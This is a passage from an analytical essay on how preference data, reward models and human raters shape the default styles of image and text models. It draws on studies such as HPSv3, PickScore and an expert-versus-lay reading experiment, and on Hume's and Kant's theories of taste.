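Raters also decided quickly. In two examples in the supplement, they averaged 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the fastest answer took just under one second. That speed favors pictures that make their effect immediately over ones that need a longer look.

Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues then kept only pairs with a "confidence level" above 95%. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that HPSv3 marks down ugliness that a user has requested. They also object that the filter discards disagreement, which is where unconventional tastes would show up. HPSv3's own paper largely supports this objection, though the filter is less strict than it sounds. The paper also mentions a threshold of 90% agreement, and one example in the supplement has a confidence of 0.98 even though only eight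 of nine raters agreed. So confidence isn't simply the share of votes, and a single dissenting vote doesn't always eliminate a pair.

Even so, a filter like this can make a mild preference look almost universal. Suppose 60% of people prefer the brighter of two equally well-made pictures, nine randomly chosen people judge each pair, and the developer keeps a pair only if at least eight agree. About 7% of the pairs survive, and the brighter picture wins in 95% of those. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between the two pictures' scores rises from 0.41 to about 2.9. With the drift penalty $\beta$ set to 1, a model that initially made bright and dim pictures equally often would then make bright ones 95% of the time, instead of the 60% that matches people's choices.

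Filtering is still reasonable, because when nearly everyone agrees, one picture is often broken, and a reward model should learn to penalize faults such as extra fingers. But the filter doesn't distinguish agreement about faults from agreement about taste. Ma and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of reliability, noting that it averaged 76.5% in their dataset and 59.9% in its predecessor. Some of that rise may come from better instructions or clearer differences between the pictures, but some probably comes from admitting only raters who agree with the artists.

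Guo and colleagues leave out one important detail, which is that fewer than half of HPSv3's training pairs came through this process. According to the supplement, the final training set had about 1.52 million pairs:

- 652,000 were the project's own comparisons.
- 350,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, a web app whose users choose between pictures made from their own prompts.
- 250,000 came from the predecessor dataset, after a model trained on hand-picked examples had filtered them.
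- 150,000 recorded which picture Midjourney users had selected.
- 120,000 came from ImageReward's dataset, whose raters, according to Caldas Vianna, worked for a professional company and mostly had university degrees.

The ages and the artists' test therefore describe only the people who judged 43% of the pairs. About a third of the pairs are individual users' own choices, with no panel to agree with. HPSv3 combines the tastes of several groups, in proportions that depended on which data its developers could obtain.

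### Reward models disagree about style

If reward models all captured a general human taste, they would give roughly the same pictures high scores. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture). An inpainting model produced 16 candidates for each prompt. The researchers paired the candidates that a reward model scored highest and lowest, then trained the inpainting model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. They repeated this with each reward model for two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

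Tuning on HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3, led to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while tuning on PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. Shen and colleagues judged this from examples and didn't measure brightness or detail, but their scores give some independent support. After BrushNet was tuned on pairs ranked by PickScore, its pictures' average HPSv2 score fell on both benchmarks, in one case from 27.51 to 27.32. Tuning on randomly chosen pairs changed that score by only 0.01. On FLUX.1 Fill, however, tuning on either reward model raised the other's score, so the two don't always conflict.

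Shen and colleagues attribute this to the models' starting points. BrushNet already made vibrant pictures, so HPSv2 pushed them too far, while FLUX.1 Fill made plain ones that benefited from more colour and detail. On the same benchmark, GPT-4 as a judge gave the higher score to PickScore's version of BrushNet (82.7 against 79.9) and to HPSv2's version of FLUX.1 Fill (84.7 against 84.2).

The disagreement could come from the raters, their instructions or the pictures they saw. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous users comparing pictures for their own prompts. HPSv2 was trained on the choices of annotators who judged pictures for other people's prompts and put image quality ahead of how well the picture matched the prompt. A person with a picture in mind may well have less use for extra detail than an annotator comparing pictures for a stranger's request. No experiment has shown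 both groups the same pictures, so this explanation is a guess.

Shen and colleagues recommend averaging the rankings of all the reward models, which gave more balanced pictures and worked well with both inpainting models. This is a sensible protection against the quirks of any one reward model. But it averages over datasets rather than people, so a dataset's weight doesn't depend on how many users share its taste. Averaging also can't remove a bias the reward models have in common.

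### Demographic bias in reward models

Some of these shared biases concern who appears in a picture. In principle, raising a reward score should improve a picture's quality without changing the person in it. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three image models, using several reward models. They raised the score by adjusting the random noise from which a picture starts, the method Mannering and colleagues used for attractive faces.

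With PickScore, the share of pictures that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. The prompts were innocuous, such as a photo of a Black woman holding a mobile phone. Skin exposure also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

In a second test, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that didn't mention race or gender. They started with pictures of people from particular groups and checked whether a classifier still assigned each picture to the same group after optimisation. With ImageReward and HPS, the family that includes HPSv2, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as white afterwards. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed the label from female to male in more than 39% of cases.

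These effects are large, but like the result for attractive faces, they don't show how often an ordinary tuned model would do the same. The race and gender labels also come from software that classifies people by appearance. A further test avoided optimisation by scoring sets of pictures that were alike except for the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of white people highest, which suggests that the scores themselves are biased. For occupations, scores also followed the share of women in each job in the United States.

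CLIP has no training on aesthetic preferences, yet in the study it generally ranked pictures of Black people last, and optimising against it changed the label from female to male in more than 26% of cases. PickScore and HPS both started from versions of CLIP, so part of their bias may come from captioned web pictures rather than from raters' choices between images. The direction of the bias also varies between reward models. Mannering and colleagues found that tuning on reward scores made faces more female, while ImageReward often turned women into men in this study. Developers therefore need to check each reward model separately.

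### Who rates text

The best-documented raters of text are still the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences", meaning the researchers' and, through them, OpenAI's. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), they also selected contractors partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, with 75% agreement as a flexible minimum, and graded their sample answers to sensitive prompts. The contractors' 73% agreement with one another therefore results partly from how OpenAI hired them.

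*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls it "extension" when contractors apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle themselves. This is a legitimate way to build a product, and easier to defend than a claim to represent everyone. The resulting style intentionally reflects only some people's taste. If the designers want hedged answers, for example, contractors who reward hedging are doing their job.

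Later projects have recruited more widely. PRISM, a research dataset from 2024, collected feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries and recorded who they were. A developer could use such data to check whether raters from different places want different styles, but it doesn't show who rated the answers behind a commercial model. Voters on Arena and similar public sites write their own requests and have no employer to please, so they resemble ordinary users more closely than contractors do. But they are self-selected, so Caldas Vianna's objection to image-rating sites applies here too. People who spend their free time comparing chatbots probably aren't typical of those who use one to write a letter.

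Developers of commercial models disclose little about how they collect ratings. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document this work, examined Google's reports on the first Gemini models and Gemini 1.5. In them, Google says it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, but doesn't make clear whether these included preference data. The survey found no account of how Google screened or trained the raters, how much preference data it collected or whether it filtered that data. An outsider therefore can't tell from these reports whether the models' prose style reflects the preferences of a broad population or of a panel as narrow as InstructGPT's. The reports date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show what Google discloses about newer models.

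Even if we knew who the raters were, we would not know whether their answers express a taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Whether style ratings are equally fragile is unknown. Participants in Vessel and colleagues' study repeated their judgments of artworks about as reliably as their judgments of faces, which suggests that people have real tastes in pictures even when they disagree. But a contractor comparing two explanations of a tax form may have no view about numbered lists until asked.

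### Models as raters

Developers increasingly use models in place of human annotators. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a preference-tuning dataset of 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference answer, built without any human annotation. People ranked the answers in a separate evaluation set. Shen and colleagues used existing reward models to create all their training pairs because human ratings are expensive. A scoring model can then pass on its original raters' tastes, and whatever it learned from its other training data, to models those raters never saw.

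If models from different developers had independent tastes, a developer could combine several of them to get something like a varied panel. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from Korean pop music. In the study, 28 versions of vision-language models ranked 278 muted music videos, and six versions of audio models ranked 373 songs. Each model compared works by the same group in pairs, five times in each order, without being given titles or popularity figures.

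The study measures agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Its value for the 14 groups ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos. These figures aren't directly comparable, because unrelated rankings give an average $W$ of $1/m$ when there are $m$ models, or 0.17 for six models and 0.04 for 28. The average correlation between pairs of models corrects for this:

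$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

$\bar{\rho}$ is 1 if every pair of models gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Its average over the 14 groups is 0.16 for songs and 0.57 for videos, so the models did agree more on videos. Audio and video models also did not consistently rank the same releases highly. The average correlation between an audio model's ranking and a video model's ranking was only 0.06.

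Some of the agreement about videos is less impressive than it looks. Many of the 28 versions are different sizes or settings of the same model, although Wang and colleagues also found substantial agreement between model families. Every model also received the same instructions to act as an experienced critic and devoted fan, and to consider choreography, camera work, styling and editing. People given such a detailed brief might also agree more than usual.

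No people ranked the same videos, so the study can't show whether the taste the models share is also a human one. The only outside comparison is with YouTube views about a week after release, for three groups. All three correlations were positive, from 0.36 to 0.66, but only one remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Views also depend on promotion and on how famous the group already is.

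The study suggests that several vision-language models may rate a video in much the same way, so a developer who added more of them would do little to broaden the range of tastes behind a default. With audio models, the result could depend heavily on which one the developer picks. One of them ranked "Hold On Tight", by the group aespa, second among the group's 30 songs, and two others ranked it last.

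## Whether some judges of style should count for more

A default that reflects only some people's taste is at fault only if they are the wrong people to rely on. HPSv3 used only raters who agreed with professional artists. This is a bias if everyone's taste is equally good, but ordinary quality control if some people are better judges, as radiologists are better than laypeople at reading X-rays. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether taste has experts in this sense, and an experiment with trained and untrained readers now offers some evidence.

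### Hume's argument for better judges

The best-known case for better judges comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts from a view that seems to rule them out. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beauty isn't a quality in objects. It exists in the mind of whoever perceives it, so a feeling of pleasure can't be false in the way a belief can.
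2. Some rankings are absurd all the same. Nobody would listen to a critic who put John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, on a level with Milton. People treat all tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit.
3. Human minds are similar enough that certain qualities tend to please. Critics learn which ones from experience, and the best evidence is work that has pleased many countries for a long time, as Homer's has.
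4. People often miss the pleasure that a work could give them, just as someone with a fever can't judge flavours.
5. A few people are much less prone to such failures, and five marks identify them.
6. The joint verdict of these true judges is the standard of taste.

The five marks are:

- strong sense, which lets a judge see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it serves its purpose
- delicacy, the ability to notice small qualities even when they are mixed with others
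- practice in a particular art, including going over the same work more than once
- comparison between different kinds and degrees of excellence
- freedom from prejudice

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine, and both call it good, except that one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the two men perceived something real that the others had missed. To conclude that leather spoils wine, Hume still needs the third premise, that people are alike enough for the same qualities to please or displease them.

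A common objection is that the argument is circular, because true judges are the people who like the best art, and the best art is whatever true judges like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that identifying judges by the five marks avoids the circle but raises new questions of value, such as whether a critic has made the right comparisons. Hume replies that whether a person has good sense or a delicate imagination is a question of fact that people can argue about with evidence. That seems right for some marks, since it is fairly easy to find out how much poetry someone has read, but it is much harder to show that they read it without prejudice.

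Interpreters also disagree about whether Hume meant his true judges to be real people or perfect ones. Ross (2008) argues in *Humean Critics* that they are real people, because practice and comparison come only from accumulated experience. She would add imaginative fluency and emotional responsiveness to Hume's list of their qualities. If true judges are real, their expertise has limits. A lifetime of reading epic poetry doesn't qualify anyone to judge architecture, and an award-winning novelist may be no better than a tax adviser at judging a model's explanation of a tax form.

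### Disagreements without a mistake

Hume accepts that no standard can settle some differences of taste, which come from temperament or from the customs of an age or country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Some readers also prefer conciseness and others rich, copious expression, which is almost exactly the choice between spare and ornate prose. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable". On his account, true judges can tell a model's developer that a passage of ornate prose is clumsy, but they can't settle whether the default should be ornate.

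Philosophers now call such a case a faultless disagreement. One person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. The idea is harder to defend than it sounds. Suppose one reader thinks the ornate version of a story is better and another thinks it isn't. If the claim is true, the second reader is mistaken, and if it is false, the first one is. There are three usual ways out:

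- Each reader is only reporting a personal taste. Then neither is mistaken, but they aren't disagreeing either, since "I like it" and "I don't" can both be true.
- The claim is true relative to one reader's taste and false relative to the other's. This keeps both the disagreement and the lack of fault, but requires a truth that varies with the judge.
- One of them is wrong, even if nobody can find out which.

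Kölbel (2020) doubts that resting on the judge's own experience is enough to make taste special, because many ordinary empirical judgments rest on experience too. A person who says that the soup is cold relies on a sensation and may still be wrong.

*Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, van der Berg's survey of theories that reduce aesthetic value to pleasure, describes a range of answers to whose pleasure counts. At one end, each person sets their own standard at each moment, a view few philosophers accept. At the other, a single ideal sensibility sets the standard for everyone. Mohan Matthen takes a middle position, in which each culture's artistic practices set the standard for its own works. This view would give American writing teachers some authority over American short stories but little over a model's default style in Korean.

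A single standard could still leave room for personal taste. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson, who defends a version of Hume's view, suggests that ideal critics could rank works identically and still have different favourites among those of equal merit. Levinson's aim was to give each critic a distinct aesthetic personality, but Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, doubts that such preferences are enough. The suggestion is still useful for choosing a default, because a panel of experts could rule out bad writing in every style and leave the choice among the good styles to someone else.

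### Why good judges should matter to everyone else

Levinson also asks why anyone who isn't an ideal critic should care what ideal critics enjoy. Refined readers' preference for Milton doesn't give someone who is happy with sentimental verse an obvious reason to switch to him.

According to *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), Levinson's answer is that the critics can lead other people to more pleasure. The critics are the people who most fully appreciate works that have pleased many kinds of people over a long time. So when they admire something less famous, there is reason to think that others could come to enjoy it too. Jeffrey Wieand is less hopeful. He doubts that people can change their tastes much, and thinks that true judges mainly show other people whether their taste is good or bad.

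If Levinson is right, experts' authority depends on a prediction about other people that can fail. *A Psychological Interpretation* points out that the critics' verdict is informative only if people's capacities for enjoyment cluster around a single peak. If they are widely spread or form separate groups, many people will get little from following the critics. In *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, Kieran (2008) argues that we can rarely know how a refined version of ourselves would respond to a work, because refinement changes a person's aesthetic character and people's life histories affect what they appreciate.

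Refining one's taste can also have drawbacks. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and fears that perfecting his taste would weaken his attachment to them. *A Psychological Interpretation* gives the example of women with four kinds of colour receptor instead of three. A wall that looks evenly painted to most people may look like a patchwork of clashing colours to them, so their finer perception could make ordinary rooms look uglier. Likewise, a reader who learns to spot every habit of a chatbot may enjoy its answers less. Hume grants that a very delicate palate can be an inconvenience, but insists that a delicate taste for beauty is always desirable. His claim is plausible for poetry but less so for routine emails that people read many times a month.

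Levinson's argument is therefore strongest where a user might want to develop their taste, as in reading or writing fiction. Someone who wants a recipe is not trying to refine their taste in recipes, so an expert's refined enjoyment gives them little reason to accept a style they dislike now.

### Kant and Bourdieu on the authority of taste

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) separates what a person finds agreeable from what they judge beautiful. Someone who likes a wine claims only that it pleases them, but calling a poem beautiful means claiming that everyone ought to agree, even though the judgment rests on a feeling and no rule or argument can prove it. Riggle explains that one of Kant's answers to what could justify this demand is that the judgment presupposes a common sense, an ideal people aim at whether or not they reach it.

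For Kant, neither a majority vote nor a panel of experts can prove that something is beautiful. He also distinguished saying that one likes something from calling it beautiful, which implies that others should agree. Preference data have a weakness here, because they usually record a rater's choice but not which kind of claim the rater was making. LAION's aesthetic predictor, for example, learned from ratings of both kinds.

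Kant may go too far in denying that other people's verdicts can settle anything. In *My Delicate Taste*, Fileva (2023) discusses a scene from a novel by Rebecca West in which a music teacher, Miss Beevor, believes that her pupil Cordelia is a genius. A far more qualified musician hears Cordelia play and reacts angrily. Fileva thinks a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place could conclude from his verdict alone that Cordelia isn't a genius. The example is persuasive, but it concerns skill on an instrument, where mistakes are easier to identify than in a choice between two good styles.

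The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was much more suspicious of experts. In *Distinction* (1979), he used French surveys from the 1960s to argue that cultural preferences follow education and social class. People from privileged families learn at home and at school how to respond to prestigious art. Their ease with it then looks like natural sensitivity, so the standard of taste treats a social advantage as a personal merit. Hume's marks are open to this charge, since practice and comparison take time and money, and the people who have had both usually decide which works deserve attention.

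According to Chicago Review's *Ideas as Aesthetics*, the literary critic Michael Clune defends expert judgment against the related objection that, if taste has no rational basis, telling someone to prefer *Madame Bovary* to *The Apprentice* is social domination. Clune answers by appealing to Hume's standard of taste, with literary scholars as the people who uphold it.

Bourdieu's evidence about where tastes come from doesn't by itself rule out that they also respond to qualities of the works. Medical knowledge also varies with class and education, yet doctors are better than other people at diagnosis. Unlike literary judgments, though, diagnoses can be checked against whether patients recover. A useful test would remove the information people use to tell prestigious work from ordinary work, then see whether experts still agree with one another and disagree with everyone else.

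### Trained writers and other readers

Early comparisons of human and machine writing relied on untrained readers. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, ordinary readers judged poems by ten well-known English-language poets alongside imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The readers were slightly worse than chance at telling them apart and rated the imitations higher, including for rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggested that readers liked the imitations because they were easier to understand. A follower of Hume would reply that people who seldom read poetry are poor judges of it, but the study had no expert panel to test this.

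Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared expert and lay readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The experts were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The lay readers were 516 college graduates born in the United States or Britain and recruited online.

The experts also wrote the human passages. Each task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. The writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same material in a prompt. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one machine passage.

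The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the excerpt. They left the passages that the writers were imitating out of the training data. The fine-tuned models gave another 90 pairs.

Three experts and about 20 lay readers judged each pair of passages without knowing who wrote them. In one task, they picked the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the author's original and picked the passage that better captured its style. Experts never judged their own work, and every reader had to explain their choices in two or three sentences.

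Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where values above 1 favour the machine.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted models | Machine passage chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned models | Machine passage chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
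| Lay readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. Each one divides the odds that readers chose the machine's passage by the odds that they chose the human's. Since every choice is between those two, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of choices that went to the machine. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the machine won a little under three times as often as it lost. The percentages for the fine-tuned models are the paper's own, and the formula gives those for the prompted models.

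The choice of judges can change the result for the prompted models. Experts strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers thought the machine's passages were slightly better written. If a developer pooled every quality judgment, the machine would win about 53% of the time, because lay readers made 19 of every 22 judgments. The human passages would win if the experts had more than about 24% of the weight. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's passages, so giving the experts more weight would reduce the margin without changing the winner.

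Do these experts have the marks of Hume's true judges? They agreed with one another much more than the lay readers did. On the quality of the prompted passages, Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the lay readers. On average, two experts made the same choice at least 70% of the time, and two lay readers about 55%. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the lay readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, but carelessness would also produce it. Showing readers some pairs of passages twice would help distinguish these explanations, since a reader with stable taste should usually repeat their choice.

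The experts' preferences also tracked the scores given by Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the experts' odds of preferring a passage were about a sixth as high at the highest possible score as at the lowest, while lay readers didn't penalise high-scoring passages. This resembles the key in the wine cask, because the experts were sensitive to a real feature of the text that other readers missed or didn't mind. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' preferences, and three measured features together accounted for about 25%, so most of what the experts responded to is still unidentified.

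Part of the experts' reaction may have been prejudice. Creative writers have reasons to resent language models, and a reader who recognises machine prose can mark it down even when nobody has labelled it. The fine-tuned results don't rule this out, because Pangram didn't detect that those passages were machine-written, and perhaps the experts didn't either. The results do show that the experts weren't simply favouring passages by their colleagues, whose style they might have recognised.

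That result also counts against a crude version of Bourdieu's charge, in which experts reward a work's pedigree and ignore the words, but not against a subtler one. The experts came from a small group of prestigious programmes, and the study cites fellowships, Rhodes scholarships and book contracts as evidence of their authority. The fine-tuned models were trained on the work of prize-winning literary authors, whose prose such programmes teach people to admire. Experts from romance publishing or advertising might have chosen differently.

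The best evidence for Levinson's answer is that fine-tuning also made the machine's passages more popular with lay readers. Experts had objected to the prompted models' prose. Lay readers hadn't minded it, but they favoured the machine's passages over the human ones even more after fine-tuning removed much of what made the prose recognisable. For the 30 authors in both conditions, the machine's share of quality choices rose by a median of 13.4 percentage points, with increases for 24 authors. Lay readers made most of those choices. So the experts' complaints were a guide to prose that untrained readers also enjoyed more.

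This inference is limited because nobody compared prompted and fine-tuned passages directly, and the prompted group included three models while the fine-tuned group had only one. Every task also named an author to imitate, so the study doesn't test what readers think of a model's default style.

### Practice and comparison, one pair at a time

The raters who supply preference data work in conditions that Hume would have thought bad for judgment. He believed a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" that hides a work's real character, and he recommended going over important works more than once. HPSv3's raters sometimes took only seconds over a pair. Hume also warned of a florid and superficial beauty that pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. A rater who chooses quickly and moves on records that first pleasure before it can fade.

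Professional raters do get practice, since some judge thousands of model outputs, but that practice may teach them more about their instructions than about good prose. By comparison, Hume meant comparing works from different ages and nations, which teaches a critic how good a piece of writing can be. A rater who sees two answers from the same model may learn only which is the better example of the model's usual style. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at once, but if all nine opened with the same kind of sentence, the ranking couldn't show that a different opening would have been better.

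No single group has all of Hume's marks. Professional writers have more practice and have made more comparisons. The user knows the purpose of the request, which Hume included under good sense, while an annotator judging a stranger's request has to guess it. Giving experts more weight therefore makes most sense for faults that practice reveals, such as clichés or badly built paragraphs. The user is usually the better judge of whether an answer suits its purpose.

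### Repetition or poor quality

In 2026, an OpenAI researcher publicly suggested another reason people dislike model prose: individual passages are often good, but readers get annoyed by seeing the same habits again and again. This would explain how people can choose a style in blind comparisons and still complain about it in daily life. It also fits the finding by Li and colleagues that preference tuning makes a model's stories more alike in style, since someone reading a single story wouldn't notice the similarity.

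Standard preference tuning can't represent such a reaction. The score $r(x,y)$ depends on one prompt and one output, and nothing in it records what the reader saw yesterday. One simple correction would subtract a cost for repetition:

$$r(x,y \mid n) = r(x,y) - c\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of times the reader has recently met the same habit and $c$ is the cost of each meeting. Suppose that fresh readers choose ornate prose over plain prose 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 points under the Bradley-Terry formula, and that each earlier encounter with ornate prose costs 0.05 points. After nine encounters, the reader slightly prefers plain prose. After 20, they choose ornate prose only 36% of the time. The raters' verdict was accurate for a first meeting, but a regular user may pass that point within days.

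The size of this harm is unknown, and it could even be a benefit at first, because people often come to like things more as they grow familiar. The study of trained writers could show either that the experts recognised poor writing or that they were tired of it. The experts made about 51 judgments each and the lay readers about 18, so the experts saw the models' habits more often during the study, and perhaps outside it too.

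Repetition and quality are also hard to separate. A cliché is usually a phrase that worked well until too many people used it. It may still seem fresh to a reader who has never met it, while an experienced reader remembers its earlier uses. Much of what Hume calls practice could be this kind of exposure. If so, experts dislike a house style early because they have already read enough to be bored by it. Hume would resist a sharp division, since he rates a florid style lower partly because readers soon tire of it. But he was writing about returning to a single work, and even an excellent opening sentence would become tiresome if every email began with it.

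To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign readers to spend two weeks with 40 passages by one model, 40 by one human author, or 40 by many different authors. Everyone would then rate the same new passages, some by the model and some by people. If repetition is the problem, the group that read many authors should rate the model's passages about as highly as the human ones, and the group that read the model should rate them lower. If the prose is simply poor, both groups should rate it poorly. Ratings from the group that read one human author would show whether readers tire of any distinctive style just as quickly. Ratings of the new human passages would help distinguish boredom with the model from general fatigue.

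An easier check may already be possible. Chakrabarty and colleagues randomised the order in which readers saw the pairs, so their data could show whether the prompted models' passages did worse late in a session than early on. A decline would support the repetition claim, but finding no decline over so few passages wouldn't refute it.

If the claim is correct, better judges alone won't solve the problem. The experts might choose a better default, but users would tire of that one too, much as Claude's web pages moved from one overused typeface to another. Raters would need to judge a series of outputs together, or developers would need to reward variety directly. Krea's reward for variety covers images made from one request, but a fix for repetitive prose would have to work across many different requests from the same user.

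## The difference between a default and a limit

A default is the style a model produces when the user doesn't mention style. A repetitive or badly chosen default matters much less if users can get another style by asking for one. If the model keeps its usual style despite an explicit request, it has a limit. In intermediate cases, the request moves the output away from the default, but not as far as the user wanted.

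Suppose a model makes dim pictures 2% of the time when users don't mention lighting. If it makes them 98% of the time when users ask for dim light, brightness is only a default. If it makes them 5% of the time, brightness is a limit, and if it makes them 60% of the time, the model has a pull toward brightness. A pull can also mean that every picture is somewhat darker than usual but none is as dark as the user described.

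A model may fail to follow a request because of a preference it acquired in tuning, because it misread the prompt, or because it never learned to draw what the user wants. If an earlier version of the same model could follow the request, later training probably caused the failure.

### How a taste can override a request

Preference tuning doesn't have to create limits, because the score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt. A reward model could give the dim picture the higher score whenever the prompt asks for dim light, and tuning would then make the image model follow such requests more often. The problem arises if bright pictures also get a bonus that ignores the prompt. When the user has asked for dim light, the gap between the scores is then

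$$r(x,y_{\text{dim}}) - r(x,y_{\text{bright}}) = f - b$$

- $f$ is the credit for doing what the prompt asks.
- $b$ is the bonus for brightness, whatever the prompt.

Suppose that before tuning the model follows 90% of requests for dim light, and that $b$ is 0.41, the gap that corresponds to raters picking the brighter picture 60% of the time. If the reward model gives no credit for following the prompt ($f = 0$), the tuned model follows 86% of the requests when the drift penalty $\beta$ is 1, but only 13.5% when $\beta$ is 0.1. If $f$ is 1, it follows more than 99.9% even when $\beta$ is 0.1. A mild preference for brightness can therefore become a default or a limit, depending on how much credit the reward model gives for following the prompt.

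### Requests for pictures that raters mark down

Guo and colleagues measured this for several reward models and tested how tuned image models respond to such requests. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs from COCO. From VisionReward, a dataset whose raters judged each aspect of a picture separately, they took 12 aspects, such as lighting, colour and detail. VisionReward's guidelines describe what deserves a bad rating on each aspect, and a language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, worked two to four of these descriptions into each caption. One rewritten prompt was for a noisy, low-quality picture with poor lighting and no background detail. Each image model made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten version.

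Guo and colleagues tested the reward models by giving them the rewritten prompt and both pictures, then counting how often the picture that better matched the prompt scored higher.

| Scorer | Trained on people's preferences | Chose the picture that fits the request |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
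| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

BLIP, like CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions. HPSv3 did worse than chance, and each newer version of HPS did worse than the one before. When the request was for a noisy, badly lit picture, HPSv3 gave a score of 0.17 to the image that matched the request and 11.56 to the clean image that didn't.

The published figures imply that the picture from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in about 90% or more of the pairs, so a scorer that always chose that picture would do about as well as CLIP-L. The high scores for BLIP-L and CLIP-L are therefore weak evidence that these models can tell which picture fits the request. HPSv3's low score is still good evidence that its preference for polish often outweighs the prompt.

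The next table shows the image models' results. Both HPSv3 columns give scores against the plain caption, because HPSv3 is useful here as a measure of conventional polish. The last column comes from a smaller Qwen model trained to rate VisionReward's aspects, and a larger drop means that more of the requested traits appeared.

| Model | Polish, plain caption | Polish, rewritten caption | Fall in trait rating |
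|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 1.09 |
| DanceFlux (tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 0.67 |
| PrefFlux (tuned to follow complex prompts) | 13.0 | 10.2 | 1.03 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 1.30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 1.14 |
| Playground 2.5 (tuned for aesthetics) | 11.3 | 7.1 | 1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 1.31 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 1.12 |
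| Nano Banana (Google) | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.26 |

DanceFlux comes closest to a limit. Its deliberately bad pictures scored higher for polish than FLUX.1-dev's ordinary ones. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its plain picture did. Some of its high polish is unsurprising, since HPSv2.1 is a predecessor of the scorer, but its trait ratings also changed the least.

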